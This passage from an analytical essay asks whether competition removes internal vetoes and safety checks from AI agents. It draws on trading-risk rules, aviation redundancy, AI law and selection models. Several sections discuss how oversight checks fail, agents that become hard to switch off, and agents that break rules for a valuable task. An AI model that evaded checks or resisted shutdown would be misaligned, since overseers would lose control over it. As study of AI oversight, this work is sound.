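The teams accepted these limits more to make their agents work reliably, which was their main difficulty, than out of concern for safety in the abstract. Among those surveyed, 80% had built their agent to increase productivity and only 12% to reduce risk. These motives fit the fourth premise, but here choosing by performance led to more checks.

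Speed also mattered less than the argument from competition suggests. Two thirds of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 interviewed cases needed immediate responses. An insurance company that waits several minutes for an agent to prepare a claim will not notice a half-second check. It might even accept a human approver if the alternative is a person doing the whole job.

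These results are now dated, because agents made more mistakes in 2025 and a person who reviewed every few steps had more to correct. Pan and colleagues think that human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, but the history of coding agents suggests that it will shrink once a cheaper check works as well.

Using data from early 2026, Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions customers' agents took through its API had a person involved in some way, and 80% had at least one safeguard. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions from limited context, and nearly half of them were in software engineering.

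### Several agents or attempts are not several vetoes

Customers also use more than one agent or model on a job. Of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 59% used several models. The interviewed teams had usually done this to send easy work to a cheaper model, to combine speech with text, or to keep an old model running because a new one broke their system. None of these reasons involves one model blocking another, so the use of several models does not by itself show a demand for committees.

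Claude Code can likewise pass parts of a job to helper agents. The helpers divide the work and have no veto over one another. Anthropic gives that power to the classifier, which can refuse a handover before a helper starts but can only attach a warning when the helper returns its results. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* offers a second opinion on proposed code changes, as an ordinary review with comments. This is closer to a check, but it becomes a veto only if the customer refuses to accept changes until they pass the review.

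A customer can also spend more to run several attempts at the same task and keep the best. Suppose the furniture maker runs five independent attempts at a haulage contract, each with a 60% chance of being acceptable. At least one will be acceptable about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). Extra vetoes instead leave the customer with fewer options. If five parts each had a veto and independently approved a contract 60% of the time, all five would approve it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

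A unified maximizer also chooses the attempt with the highest score, so spending on extra attempts is no sign of demand for vetoes. Extra attempts can even make a veto more necessary. If each attempt has a 20% chance of offering the haulier the customer list, the chance that at least one of five attempts offers it is 67%. When the score counts only money, that attempt will probably produce the cheapest contract, and the company will sign it unless something stops it.

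## Rules, contracts and liability that call for internal checks

A furniture maker that saves money on a cheap contract, and bears little of the harm if its customer list leaks, has only a weak reason to pay for an internal veto that could block the deal. A law, a large customer or an insurer can give it a stronger reason. If enough of them require constraints, agents with vetoes could win in the market even though the vetoes make them slower.

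### How a binding rule changes the comparison

Suppose two developers sell purchasing agents to 1,000 companies. Each sale earns £100, and a privacy check costs the developer £3 per sale. Similar products split the market equally, but if only one developer leaves out the check, its agent is slightly faster and wins 600 of the customers. A developer's profit then depends on both choices:

| | Rival includes the check | Rival leaves it out |
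|---|---|---|
| Developer includes the check | £48,500 | £38,800 |
| Developer leaves it out | £60,000 | £50,000 |

Each developer earns more by leaving out the check, whatever its rival does, so both leave it out. If the law requires the check, both earn £48,500, only £1,500 less than if neither had it. The £3 cost hurts a developer far less than losing the 100 customers it would lose by paying that cost alone.

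A voluntary promise doesn't have this effect, because either developer could still gain £11,500 by breaking it. A badly enforced law can fail for the same reason. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed £115,000 to outweigh the gain. Even under a well-enforced law, developers can compete by making the check faster or more lenient, and rivals the law doesn't cover keep their advantage.

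The effect of a rule also depends on whether it requires safe behaviour or a particular structure. If it only requires safe behaviour, such as never leaking customer data, a unified maximizer could comply by giving privacy enough weight. A rule that requires a particular structure, such as a component that can stop data from leaving, excludes any system in which nothing can block the agent's decision. Only structural rules directly protect vetoes from competition, though a strict enough behavioural rule may push builders towards the same design.

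### Checks on orders to the stock market

American stock trading had a similar problem in 2010, when some brokers let customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's identification code, an arrangement known as "naked" access. Customers wanted it because checks slowed their trades, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). The paper also describes the futures broker MF Global, which removed trading limits to gain speed and then lost $141.5 million to a rogue trader in February 2008.

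The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with Rule 15c3-5. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which sets out the rule and the reasons for it, cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily share trading. Some brokers had refused to offer it because of the danger. The SEC thought that without a rule they could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to follow the others. The SEC was not writing about AI, but its reasoning is close to the argument from competition. However, the 38% figure also means that most trading still went through some kind of check, so competition had not yet eliminated checks.

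The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurances. The rule also covers the broker's trading for its own account, where the same errors can occur.

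Checking after the trade would be too late. The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to put a filter between its trading program and the exchange, even if the broker can show that the program rarely makes mistakes. The rule doesn't restrict how the program chooses its trades, so the program itself can be a pure unified maximizer. The rule therefore created a market for filters, but not for programs that choose their trades by internal committee.

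The SEC estimated that compliance would cost 1,375 brokers $114.4 million at first and $112.9 million a year afterwards, a little over $80,000 per broker in each case. Several firms replied that the technology alone would cost some of them $1 million a year or more. Others warned that the delay from the checks would ruin some trading strategies and that small brokers would lose a cheap way to match the speed of large ones. The SEC accepted that some small brokers might suffer, but said the ban on naked access applied to everyone. A rule like this removes the disadvantage of having checks, but it can favour large firms, which spread the fixed cost over more trades.

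### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in one morning when the rule had been in force for about a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. It is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on and did not retest the function.

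On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. It sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, which led to over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way.

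Knight's checks examined orders before they reached this program, and nothing compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff watched the firm's positions on a system that gave no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. An internal check on an AI agent could fail as Knight's order checks did if it reviews the agent's plan but not the commands the agent finally runs.

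Most of the loss fell on Knight itself, so the case doesn't fit the usual explanation that firms skimp on safety because other people bear the harm. Knight had a strong reason to want these checks but apparently didn't realise it lacked them. Its review for the new rule had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked. After losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because a trading desk used test data by mistake, Knight had fixed only that system. A legal requirement can make a firm look for such gaps, but Knight's review under this one wasn't thorough enough.

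Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013), which was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost.

Other firms also had gaps in their checks. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 people across the industry. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Two thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had had at least one program run out of control. The rule applies to brokers and doesn't cover futures, so these firms were not necessarily breaking it. But the interviews suggest that firms still face pressure to drop checks wherever they have discretion. Interviewees at every level of the industry wanted regulators to set common standards.

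### How much delay the required checks add

Putting the check at the exchange may be the best way to avoid a disadvantage between rivals because, as the Chicago Fed points out, it slows everyone equally there. When each broker runs its own check, a faster check is still an advantage, and suppliers have competed to provide one. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* describes a product for the London Stock Exchange that takes less than 500 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA* reports a time of under 60 nanoseconds for a product that the supplier advertises as complying with Rule 15c3-5. Both products run on chips with circuits configured for a single task.

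In the London trading races that Aquilina and colleagues measured, the winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds. A check that takes half a microsecond would use up 5% to 10% of that lead, and one that takes 60 nanoseconds would use up about 1% at most. The check times are a supplier's figures and leave out the rest of the broker's system. Still, they suggest that simple checks can survive even in high-frequency trading, where they had seemed least likely to.

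The checks are fast because they only compare numbers such as quantity, value and price with fixed limits. In Markets Media's *Market Access Rule the Critical Test for Compliance*, a commentator named Hildyard asks whether such controls can ever be effective when firms have an incentive to make them as quick, and therefore as simple, as possible. A numerical limit might well have stopped Knight's orders, but a check that fast could not judge whether a haulage contract exposes customers' data. If a law requires a check but no test of how much it misses, the purchasing agent could end up with a privacy part that does little more than search for the word "customer".

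### Flight-control computers

Aviation regulators often start from a required result. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, gives a common requirement that flight-critical components have a probability of failure no greater than 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. This requires safe behaviour but doesn't specify how many computers an aircraft should have.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ is very hard to meet with one computer, though. If either of two computers can keep the aircraft safe and they fail independently, each may fail up to about once in 30,000 missions (a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the square root of 10⁻⁹) instead of once in a billion. But if even 1% of one computer's failures also affect the other, the chance of losing both is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times the limit. A strict requirement on results can therefore lead manufacturers to build in redundancy, but this works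 only if the failures are close to independent.

After two crashes, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, required changes to the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA (2020) found that in both accidents false data from a single sensor had triggered MCAS, and that the crews had been unable to manage the results. The original design had passed certification, so certification alone had not ensured that the aircraft had a second check on that data.

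The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash. Boeing then changed the software to use both of the aircraft's sensors and to activate only once each time they detect a dangerous angle. It also added a monitor that works across the flight-control computers and stops erroneous commands to the stabiliser. The FAA had insisted that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure. This internal check therefore took over a job from people because they might be too slow, much as the classifier did in Claude Code.

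An airworthiness directive made four design changes to the 737 MAX compulsory, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. One was an alert that appears when the two sensors disagree. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The directive barred airlines from flying the aircraft without the alert.

A redundant part can also stop working without anybody noticing. Until recently, US rules could allow an aircraft in which one hidden failure, combined with a second failure, would be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such combinations. The purchasing agent has the same weakness if the system treats silence from a crashed privacy part as approval. The company would still appear to have a veto, and might not discover the failure until the agent had sent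 the list.

All these aircraft components serve the same goal, and no regulator requires two flight-control computers to have different goals, so the components are evidence about ensembles and filters.

### AI law in Europe and proposals in the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them with a button or something similar. For most uses of AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

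These requirements call for structure that is mostly outside the agent. The rule on identification gives each of two external approvers a veto. The stop button lets a person interrupt the system without approving each action beforehand. A unified maximizer could comply if the button worked, so a serious test of compliance would have to check both the button and whether the agent interferes with it.

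The Act has not yet put this pressure on the market. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. An agent that orders timber would probably not count as high-risk.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main AI proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None had become law by then. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third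 parties.

The blocking powers would enforce safe behaviour from outside by letting the government veto a model's release, whereas an agent's privacy part vetoes one contract at a time. A regulator might accept internal checks as evidence that a model is safe, but it could also accept a unified agent that did well in the regulator's tests.

Liability also doesn't dictate an agent's design, but it changes who gains from a check. In the earlier example, checks cost the furniture maker £4 per action and prevented £10 of harm, only £1 of which would have fallen on the company. If the developer is liable for the other £9, the company still loses £3 per action by having the checks, but the developer saves £9. The developer could cut its price by £4 per action to persuade the company to keep the checks, or refuse to sell the agent without them. The checks could then stay in place even though buyers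 would otherwise remove them.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. A developer worth £50 million that faces a 1% chance of causing £1 billion of damage expects to cause £10 million of harm, but it can lose at most £50 million, so its expected loss is only £500,000. If a check that removed the danger cost £1 million, the developer would save money on average by leaving it out. Compulsory insurance or a rule requiring the check could narrow this gap.

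### Insurers and Microsoft's draft code

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to ask how the agent works, but it can also refuse to cover them. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Under such an exclusion, the company that runs the agent gets no discount for good checks, but it bears more of the loss, which may make it more careful.

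A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has taken another approach by linking insurance to a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The standard includes safeguards to stop an agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways, so companies that want the cover must meet requirements that partly concern how the agent is built. But companies can choose not to buy the cover, so the standard has much less force than Rule 15c3-5. It would have more if large customers refused by contract to deal with uninsured agents, because that term would bind every supplier that wanted their business, much as a law would.

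Microsoft has proposed constraints on its own models without being compelled to. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it appeared in September 2026, but planned to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

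The draft code sets requirements for how an agent behaves. A purchasing agent that followed it would accept the privacy part's refusal and not look for another way to send the list. The code would therefore make existing checks harder to get round, but it doesn't require Microsoft to build any.

A unified maximizer could try to follow a strict rule by attaching a huge penalty to breaking it. If the penalty is £1 billion and a £100 timber order has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a breach, the expected penalty is £1,000, so the agent refuses the order. With a smaller penalty, a large enough gain could justify a deliberate breach. A veto that applies only when a breach is reasonably likely avoids both problems, so for rules that must hold whatever the gain, a separate check may be easier to build than a single objective with the right penalty.

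Because the code is voluntary, Microsoft alone is at a disadvantage if rivals' models complete tasks that its own models abandon. Some customers may trust Microsoft more because its models stop, but others will notice only that the task failed.

### Customers and governments that want fewer constraints

Governments are also customers, and they don't always want limits on how they can use AI. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop them, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged this in court. The dispute shows that a developer that sets similar limits may lose far more than one contract.

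The dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses a model. Anthropic's two exceptions limited the customer, unlike a privacy part, which limits the agent. The department objected to a supplier having a say over its operations, but it might still want an agent with vetoes set by its own officers. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the department soon afterwards, said it would keep running its own safety classifiers. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a powerful customer may punish a supplier for imposing constraints, but weaker evidence that it wants agents without internal checks.

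Binding rules face opposition too. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Earlier that month, though, Reuters had quoted him as not minding guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China. That condition applies the argument from competition to countries, since an American law could treat all American developers equally and still put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

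Regulators sometimes abandon checks they had planned to require. In 2015 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed requiring automatic pre-trade checks at three levels, including trading firms and their brokers. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) dropped the proposal. By then, stock brokers had been subject to a binding rule for nine years, so similar trading programs faced different requirements in two closely related markets.

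Firms may also move to escape a rule. The Chicago Fed warned in 2010 that limits on high-speed trading in one country might just send traders to a country with weaker controls. Aircraft manufacturers have less to gain from moving, because they need approval wherever they want to sell. When the FAA consulted on its 2024 safety rule, almost all the organisations that commented asked it to match the European version more closely, because meeting two sets of requirements for one design was expensive. The FAA largely agreed. AI developers that sell in both the US and Europe could want a common standard for the same reason. Rival armed forces have no such incentive, because neither needs the other's approval to deploy an agent.

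## How strongly competition selects between designs

In many markets, no rule requires every competitor to include a veto. Agents with vetoes could still survive there if the market removes them slowly or rewards the safety they provide. The fifth premise of the argument from competition is that neither happens, because selection is strong enough to displace the costlier design.

### The conditions for selection

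The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three. Users adapt agents to different tasks and give them different limits. Developers build new versions from old ones, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. Customers adopt more of the agents that are accurate or cheap, or that at least seem useful.

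Hendrycks expects this process to wear down restrictions. An agent told never to break the law will generally do worse than one told not to get caught, which has more options. An agent that is easy to switch off is also less likely to last than one that has become hard to remove, so the off-switch part could put the purchasing agent at a disadvantage even if no customer disliked that part. Hendrycks recommends giving agents an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, but warns that evolutionary pressure may subvert any internal constraint.

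The three conditions are easy to meet, but they only show that selection occurs. They would hold whether agents without vetoes spread 0.1% faster or ten times faster. In Hendrycks's main historical example, the difference between designs was huge. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had separate components and explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learnt by playing against itself, had neither, but it could easily have beaten Deep Blue and could learn other games too. A privacy check that slows an agent by a few per cent is a much smaller handicap than Deep Blue's.

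*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes selection from competitive pressure, which can exist even when nothing adapts. Two developers bidding for one contract with finished products are competing, but selection occurs only if somebody later copies the winner or drops the loser. Selection can also occur without competition, as when a company with no rivals tests fifty versions of its agent and keeps the one that scores best. Hammond and colleagues count training and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators as sources of selection, so a law that bans a design is part of the selection process.

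### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose that in each round the number of agents with vetoes grows by some factor, and the number without them grows by a factor 1 + *s* times as large. If *x* is the share without vetoes, the odds *x*/(1 − *x*) are multiplied by 1 + *s* every round. Going from a 50% share to 90% raises the odds from 1 to 9, which takes

ln 9 / ln(1 + *s*)

rounds. This is about 45 rounds if *s* is 5%, and 10 if it is 25%.

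The delays from earlier sections give some idea of the size of *s*. If an agent grows in proportion to how fast it works, *s* is the extra time the check takes.

| Check that the rival leaves out | *s* | Rounds from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on 30% of actions (assumed times) | 1.6% | 138 |
| StepGuard's model on every action | about 8% | 29 |
| Manager who approves every action (assumed times) | 200% | 2 |

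The table leaves out the good deals that the checks block and the accidents they prevent, but it helps explain why coding agents quickly lost their human approvers and kept their classifiers. A design that takes three times as long nearly disappears after two rounds, while one that is 1.6% slower could remain common for a very long time.

The time this takes depends on the length of a round. If customers reconsider their agent once a year, 45 rounds take 45 years. If developers copy one another's designs every month, 45 rounds take less than four years. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could eventually last minutes or less. But a furniture maker can't learn in a few minutes whether a haulage contract was good. Selection that fast would have to rely on an automatic score, and whether the vetoes survived would then depend on what the score measured.

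The calculation also assumes that *s* stays constant, although the cost of checks has been falling. If *s* starts at 5% and halves every ten rounds, all the later rounds together only roughly double the odds, and the share of agents without vetoes levels off at about 68%. Such a fall is plausible, since Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers became far cheaper to run within about a year.

### Other differences between the products

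Customers choose between whole products, which also differ in price, brand and the quality of the underlying model. If these differences randomly shift the odds by about 20% a round, they typically change the logarithm of the odds by about 0.2√*n* over *n* rounds. A steady advantage of 5% adds about 0.049*n*, so it takes about 17 rounds to match the random changes. An advantage of 1.6% takes about 159 rounds. Until then, the winning product will often have succeeded for reasons unrelated to that advantage.

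Some differences between products persist, such as one developer having the best model. If that developer includes vetoes, its better model might make its product spread 20% faster, while leaving out vetoes makes a rival's product spread 5% faster. The developer still gains on the rival by about 14% a round (1.20/1.05). The vetoes then spread with the model, much as a slightly harmful gene can spread when it sits next to a very useful one, until a rival can match the model and leave out the vetoes. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible in a mature market with nearly identical products, where a few per cent can decide a sale, and the market for AI agents isn't like that yet.

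### A few developers who choose deliberately

The share calculation also suits a market with many small developers better than one with a few large ones. In contrast to the evolutionary story, Hendrycks imagines a laboratory, OpenMind, that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to compete. Its researchers then determine what nearly all AI agents are like. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable and expects many competing agents.

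The present market has features of both stories. Hammond and colleagues note that only well-resourced organisations can afford to build leading models, so many different agents are likely to run on a few similar ones, though new developers have sometimes built competitive models more cheaply. A large developer can therefore change the outcome with one decision. If agents without vetoes took 45 rounds to reach 90% of the market, a developer with a 40% share could bring them back to 50% by adding a veto to its product. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code similarly changed the approver for many users at once.

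Large developers can just as easily remove vetoes. A firm that expects a veto to lose it customers may remove it before any have left, so competitive pressure could produce a result that selection would have taken years to reach. Deliberate choice makes the outcome less predictable from *s*, but it doesn't reliably favour safety.

What developers build into a model can also affect how it responds to selection. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models repeatedly played a game where they could gain by acting selfishly, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Under the same selection rule, populations of Claude kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, while GPT-4's rate started around 70% and declined, and Gemini's was often below 60%. These were early models in a simple game, so the figures are weak evidence about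 current products.

### Average growth and long-run growth

Which design wins also depends on how often it fails and whether its copies fail together. Suppose that design A has no vetoes and normally grows 10% a period, but has a 2% chance of a disaster that destroys 90% of its business. Design B has vetoes and normally grows 7%, with a 0.2% chance of the same disaster. Their average growth factors are

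A: 0.98 × 1.10 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 1.080

B: 0.998 × 1.07 + 0.002 × 0.10 = 1.068.

A is ahead on average. But a business that loses 90% has to grow tenfold to recover, and an average over possible outcomes hides this. The growth factor that a single business approaches over a long period comes from multiplying the outcomes, each raised to the power of its probability:

A: 1.10^0.98 × 0.10^0.02 = 1.048

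B: 1.07^0.998 × 0.10^0.002 = 1.065.

Over 100 periods, A grows about 2,200-fold on average and B about 720-fold. A's average is high because of the 13% of cases in which it never has a disaster and grows almost 14,000-fold. In the median case, A has two disasters and grows 114-fold, while B has none and grows 868-fold.

The long-run figure applies if all copies of a design fail together. Copies of one model may well fail together because they share its weaknesses, and a scandal about one could drive customers away from all. The average applies if failures are independent and there are very many copies, because about 2% of A's copies then have a disaster in each period and the rest more than make up for the loss.

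*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) assumes that, in intermediate cases, copies share one outcome in some periods and have separate outcomes in others. On the same assumption, B grows faster than A if the outcome is shared in more than about 42% of periods. Estimates of how often AI agents fail together could therefore matter as much as estimates of how often they fail.

B's advantage may also come too late. A has an even chance of going 34 periods without a disaster, and if B has none either, A will be about 2.6 times as large as B by then. Investors may have stopped funding B long before A's first disaster.

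For competition to favour vetoes, a disaster must also hurt the business whose agent caused it. If customers bear most of the harm and the business loses only 10%, the long-run factors become 1.096 for A, the agent without vetoes, and 1.070 for B. Competition then favours A even over the long run.

### Selecting agents for doing the task or following the rules

*Alignment by Socialization* examines this dependence on rewards in a mathematical model. Copies of an agent form a *lineage*, and they all face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule that forbids it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that took that action produces *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

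Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. If a share *f* of the copies does the task, the lineage's long-run growth is the exponential of

0.8 ln(*mf*) + 0.2 ln(*m*(1 − *f*)),

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. If *m* is 2, the lineage then grows by about 21% a generation. A single copy following this mixture succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always did the task. But a lineage whose copies all did the task would die out the first time the environment rewarded the rule.

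Brennan and colleagues compare three agents that choose between the two actions. The first always does the task. The second scores each action by adding the values of the task and the rule, using fixed weights, and is more likely to choose the action with the higher score. The third learns from experience how often each action is rewarded in each situation. In a *sandbox*, where an automatic scorer rewards only finished tasks, the agent that always does the task spreads fastest.

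They then calculated how the three would fare with human judges in 144 kinds of situation. In 60 of these, the judges never reward the task. The agent that always did the task lasted an average of 1.6 generations. With the best possible weights, the second agent's lineage grew about 7% less per generation than the ideal one. The learning agent did worse than the second agent at first but overtook it after about 1,260 generations, and after 20,000 it was within about 0.5% of the ideal.

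The agent with fixed weights is the closest to a unified maximizer, though it chooses partly at random. It has the same weakness as the furniture maker's unified agent, which traded the customer list for cheaper haulage. If the weights respond to the value of the task at all, a valuable enough task will outweigh any rule, including one that the judges never want broken. But the comparison doesn't favour vetoes as such, because the learning agent can also calculate a single score for each action, and Brennan and colleagues attribute its success to learning a different balance for each situation.

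Their *prohibition* is closer to a veto because it makes the task action unavailable in one situation, whatever the agent learns. In their example, agents encounter a situation 139 times in which humans never reward the task. A learning agent that starts with no preference for or against the task performs it about 4.5 times on average, while the prohibited agent never does. If one observed violation ends the whole deployment, a deployment with a single copy of the learning agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving all 139 encounters.

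A mistaken prohibition is just as dangerous in this model. If humans reward the task 5% of the time, a lineage that prohibits it dies out after an average of 20 encounters, because none of its copies did the task when it was rewarded. This is much too harsh for most products, since the furniture maker is unlikely to abandon its purchasing agent over one missed bargain. An appendix relaxes the assumption so that wrongly refusing a task eliminates only a share θ of the copies, while a violation still eliminates all of them. Refusing every time then maximises growth as long as the task is rewarded no more than 1 − θ of the time. With θ at 10%, this holds even if the veto is wrong in nine cases out of ten.

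Later training can undo what an agent has learnt. After 100 encounters that rewarded following the rule, the learning agent needs about 100 sandbox encounters before it does the task half the time, but it is more likely than not to break the rule at least once within the first 12. In tests, small neural networks that learnt only from their newest experience broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox encounters with each situation. A network that kept training on its whole history broke it 12% of the time after 21 encounters. By definition, later training doesn't change the prohibition. A classifier outside the model is partly protected too, because training the planner doesn't change the classifier, but a developer can still remove it.

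These results come from a model with two actions and no option to ask a person. They also depend on humans noticing bad conduct and punishing it. A furniture maker that looks only at its haulage bill and never hears about leaked data cannot punish the leak, so it is in effect running a sandbox.

### Coalitions and dictatorships

Ngo, who favours building agents as coalitions, thinks competition between groups can protect these coalitions. A critic had argued that a coalition of subagents is unstable because its members may pick a leader at random, and the agent then acts as a single maximizer. Ngo conceded that coalitions can collapse this way, as countries fall into dictatorship, but replied that countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by those that don't.

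Whether this works depends on two rates. Suppose that coalitions grow faster than dictatorships by a proportion *s* each round, but a fraction δ of them collapse into dictatorships and none recover. The share of coalitions then settles at

1 − δ(1 + *s*)/*s*.

If coalitions' growth advantage *s* is 5% and their rate of collapse δ is 2%, 58% of the population remain coalitions. If δ is also 5%, coalitions disappear, even though they still grow faster than their rivals. Ngo's claim therefore holds only if coalitions' advantage is larger than their rate of collapse, but Ngo doesn't estimate either.

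Another commenter replied that the advantage of democracies may be temporary. Democracies became dominant only from the eighteenth century onwards, and the commenter expects their dominance to end once AI can do nearly all the work. Wages could then fall below what people need to live on, and dictatorships could become viable again or even overtake democracies. On this view, a group keeps its say partly because the rest need its labour. An agent's privacy part would then be in a weak position, since the planner can order timber without it. A part that has information the planner lacks, such as which kinds of plan usually fail, would be in a stronger position.

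A commenter on Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* argued that evolution favours coalition-building over the pursuit of power, because well-coordinated groups detect and destroy power-seekers early. The commenter cited the Persian and Roman empires, which were known for tolerating local customs. But conquered provinces that kept their religion couldn't veto the emperor's wars, so the empires are better evidence for giving each part of an agent a protected area of its own than for letting it veto any decision.

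The essay similarly acknowledges that an organisation can become dysfunctional when many subagents weigh in on every decision, and it proposes clear boundaries between their responsibilities. A veto limited to customer data would fit this proposal. The essay also assumes that outside incentives are not the dominant influence on the agent's behaviour. Premise 5 is about markets where they are, so the essay's account of stable coalitions may not apply there.

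### Companies run by AI agents

A legal proposal gives a different reason to expect selection for unified agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the law recognise "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI agents would run. Such a corporation could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A digital key would control its actions, and the AI manager holding the key could give other AIs limited permissions.

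Arbel and colleagues argue that these corporations would come to behave like single agents with consistent goals, even if nobody could tell how many AIs were inside. Any AI needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so a manager would share full control only with AIs it trusted to want the same things. Some managers would choose badly and share full control with an AI whose goals conflicted with their own. Each AI would then rush to spend the corporation's assets before the other did. The corporation would run out of money, lose its access to computing power and stop operating, so the corporations that survived would be those whose controllers agreed.

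No such corporations exist yet, so this is a prediction about a market that would first need new laws. The prediction also applies more to the power to act than to the power to refuse. Two AIs that can both spend may empty an account within minutes, but a privacy part that can only veto can't spend anything. It could still ruin the corporation by blocking every sale while there were bills to pay, so selection would act against vetoes that are too broad, though less strongly than against a second AI with full control.

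Arbel and colleagues also expect the surviving corporations to contain many internal checks. A manager that shared no permissions would be safe from betrayal but could accomplish far less than one that employed a thousand other AIs. Successful managers would therefore delegate and use audits, monitoring and spending limits, such as a $100 cap on one helper's purchases. A corporation could therefore be unified at the top and still have many filters at lower levels.

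Managers would also have a legal reason to keep these filters, because the corporation would be liable for any action taken with its key and couldn't blame a helper. But the filters would protect the managers' goals, so a filter that protected customers' privacy would last only if leaks cost the corporation more than the filter did, or if the managers cared about privacy themselves.
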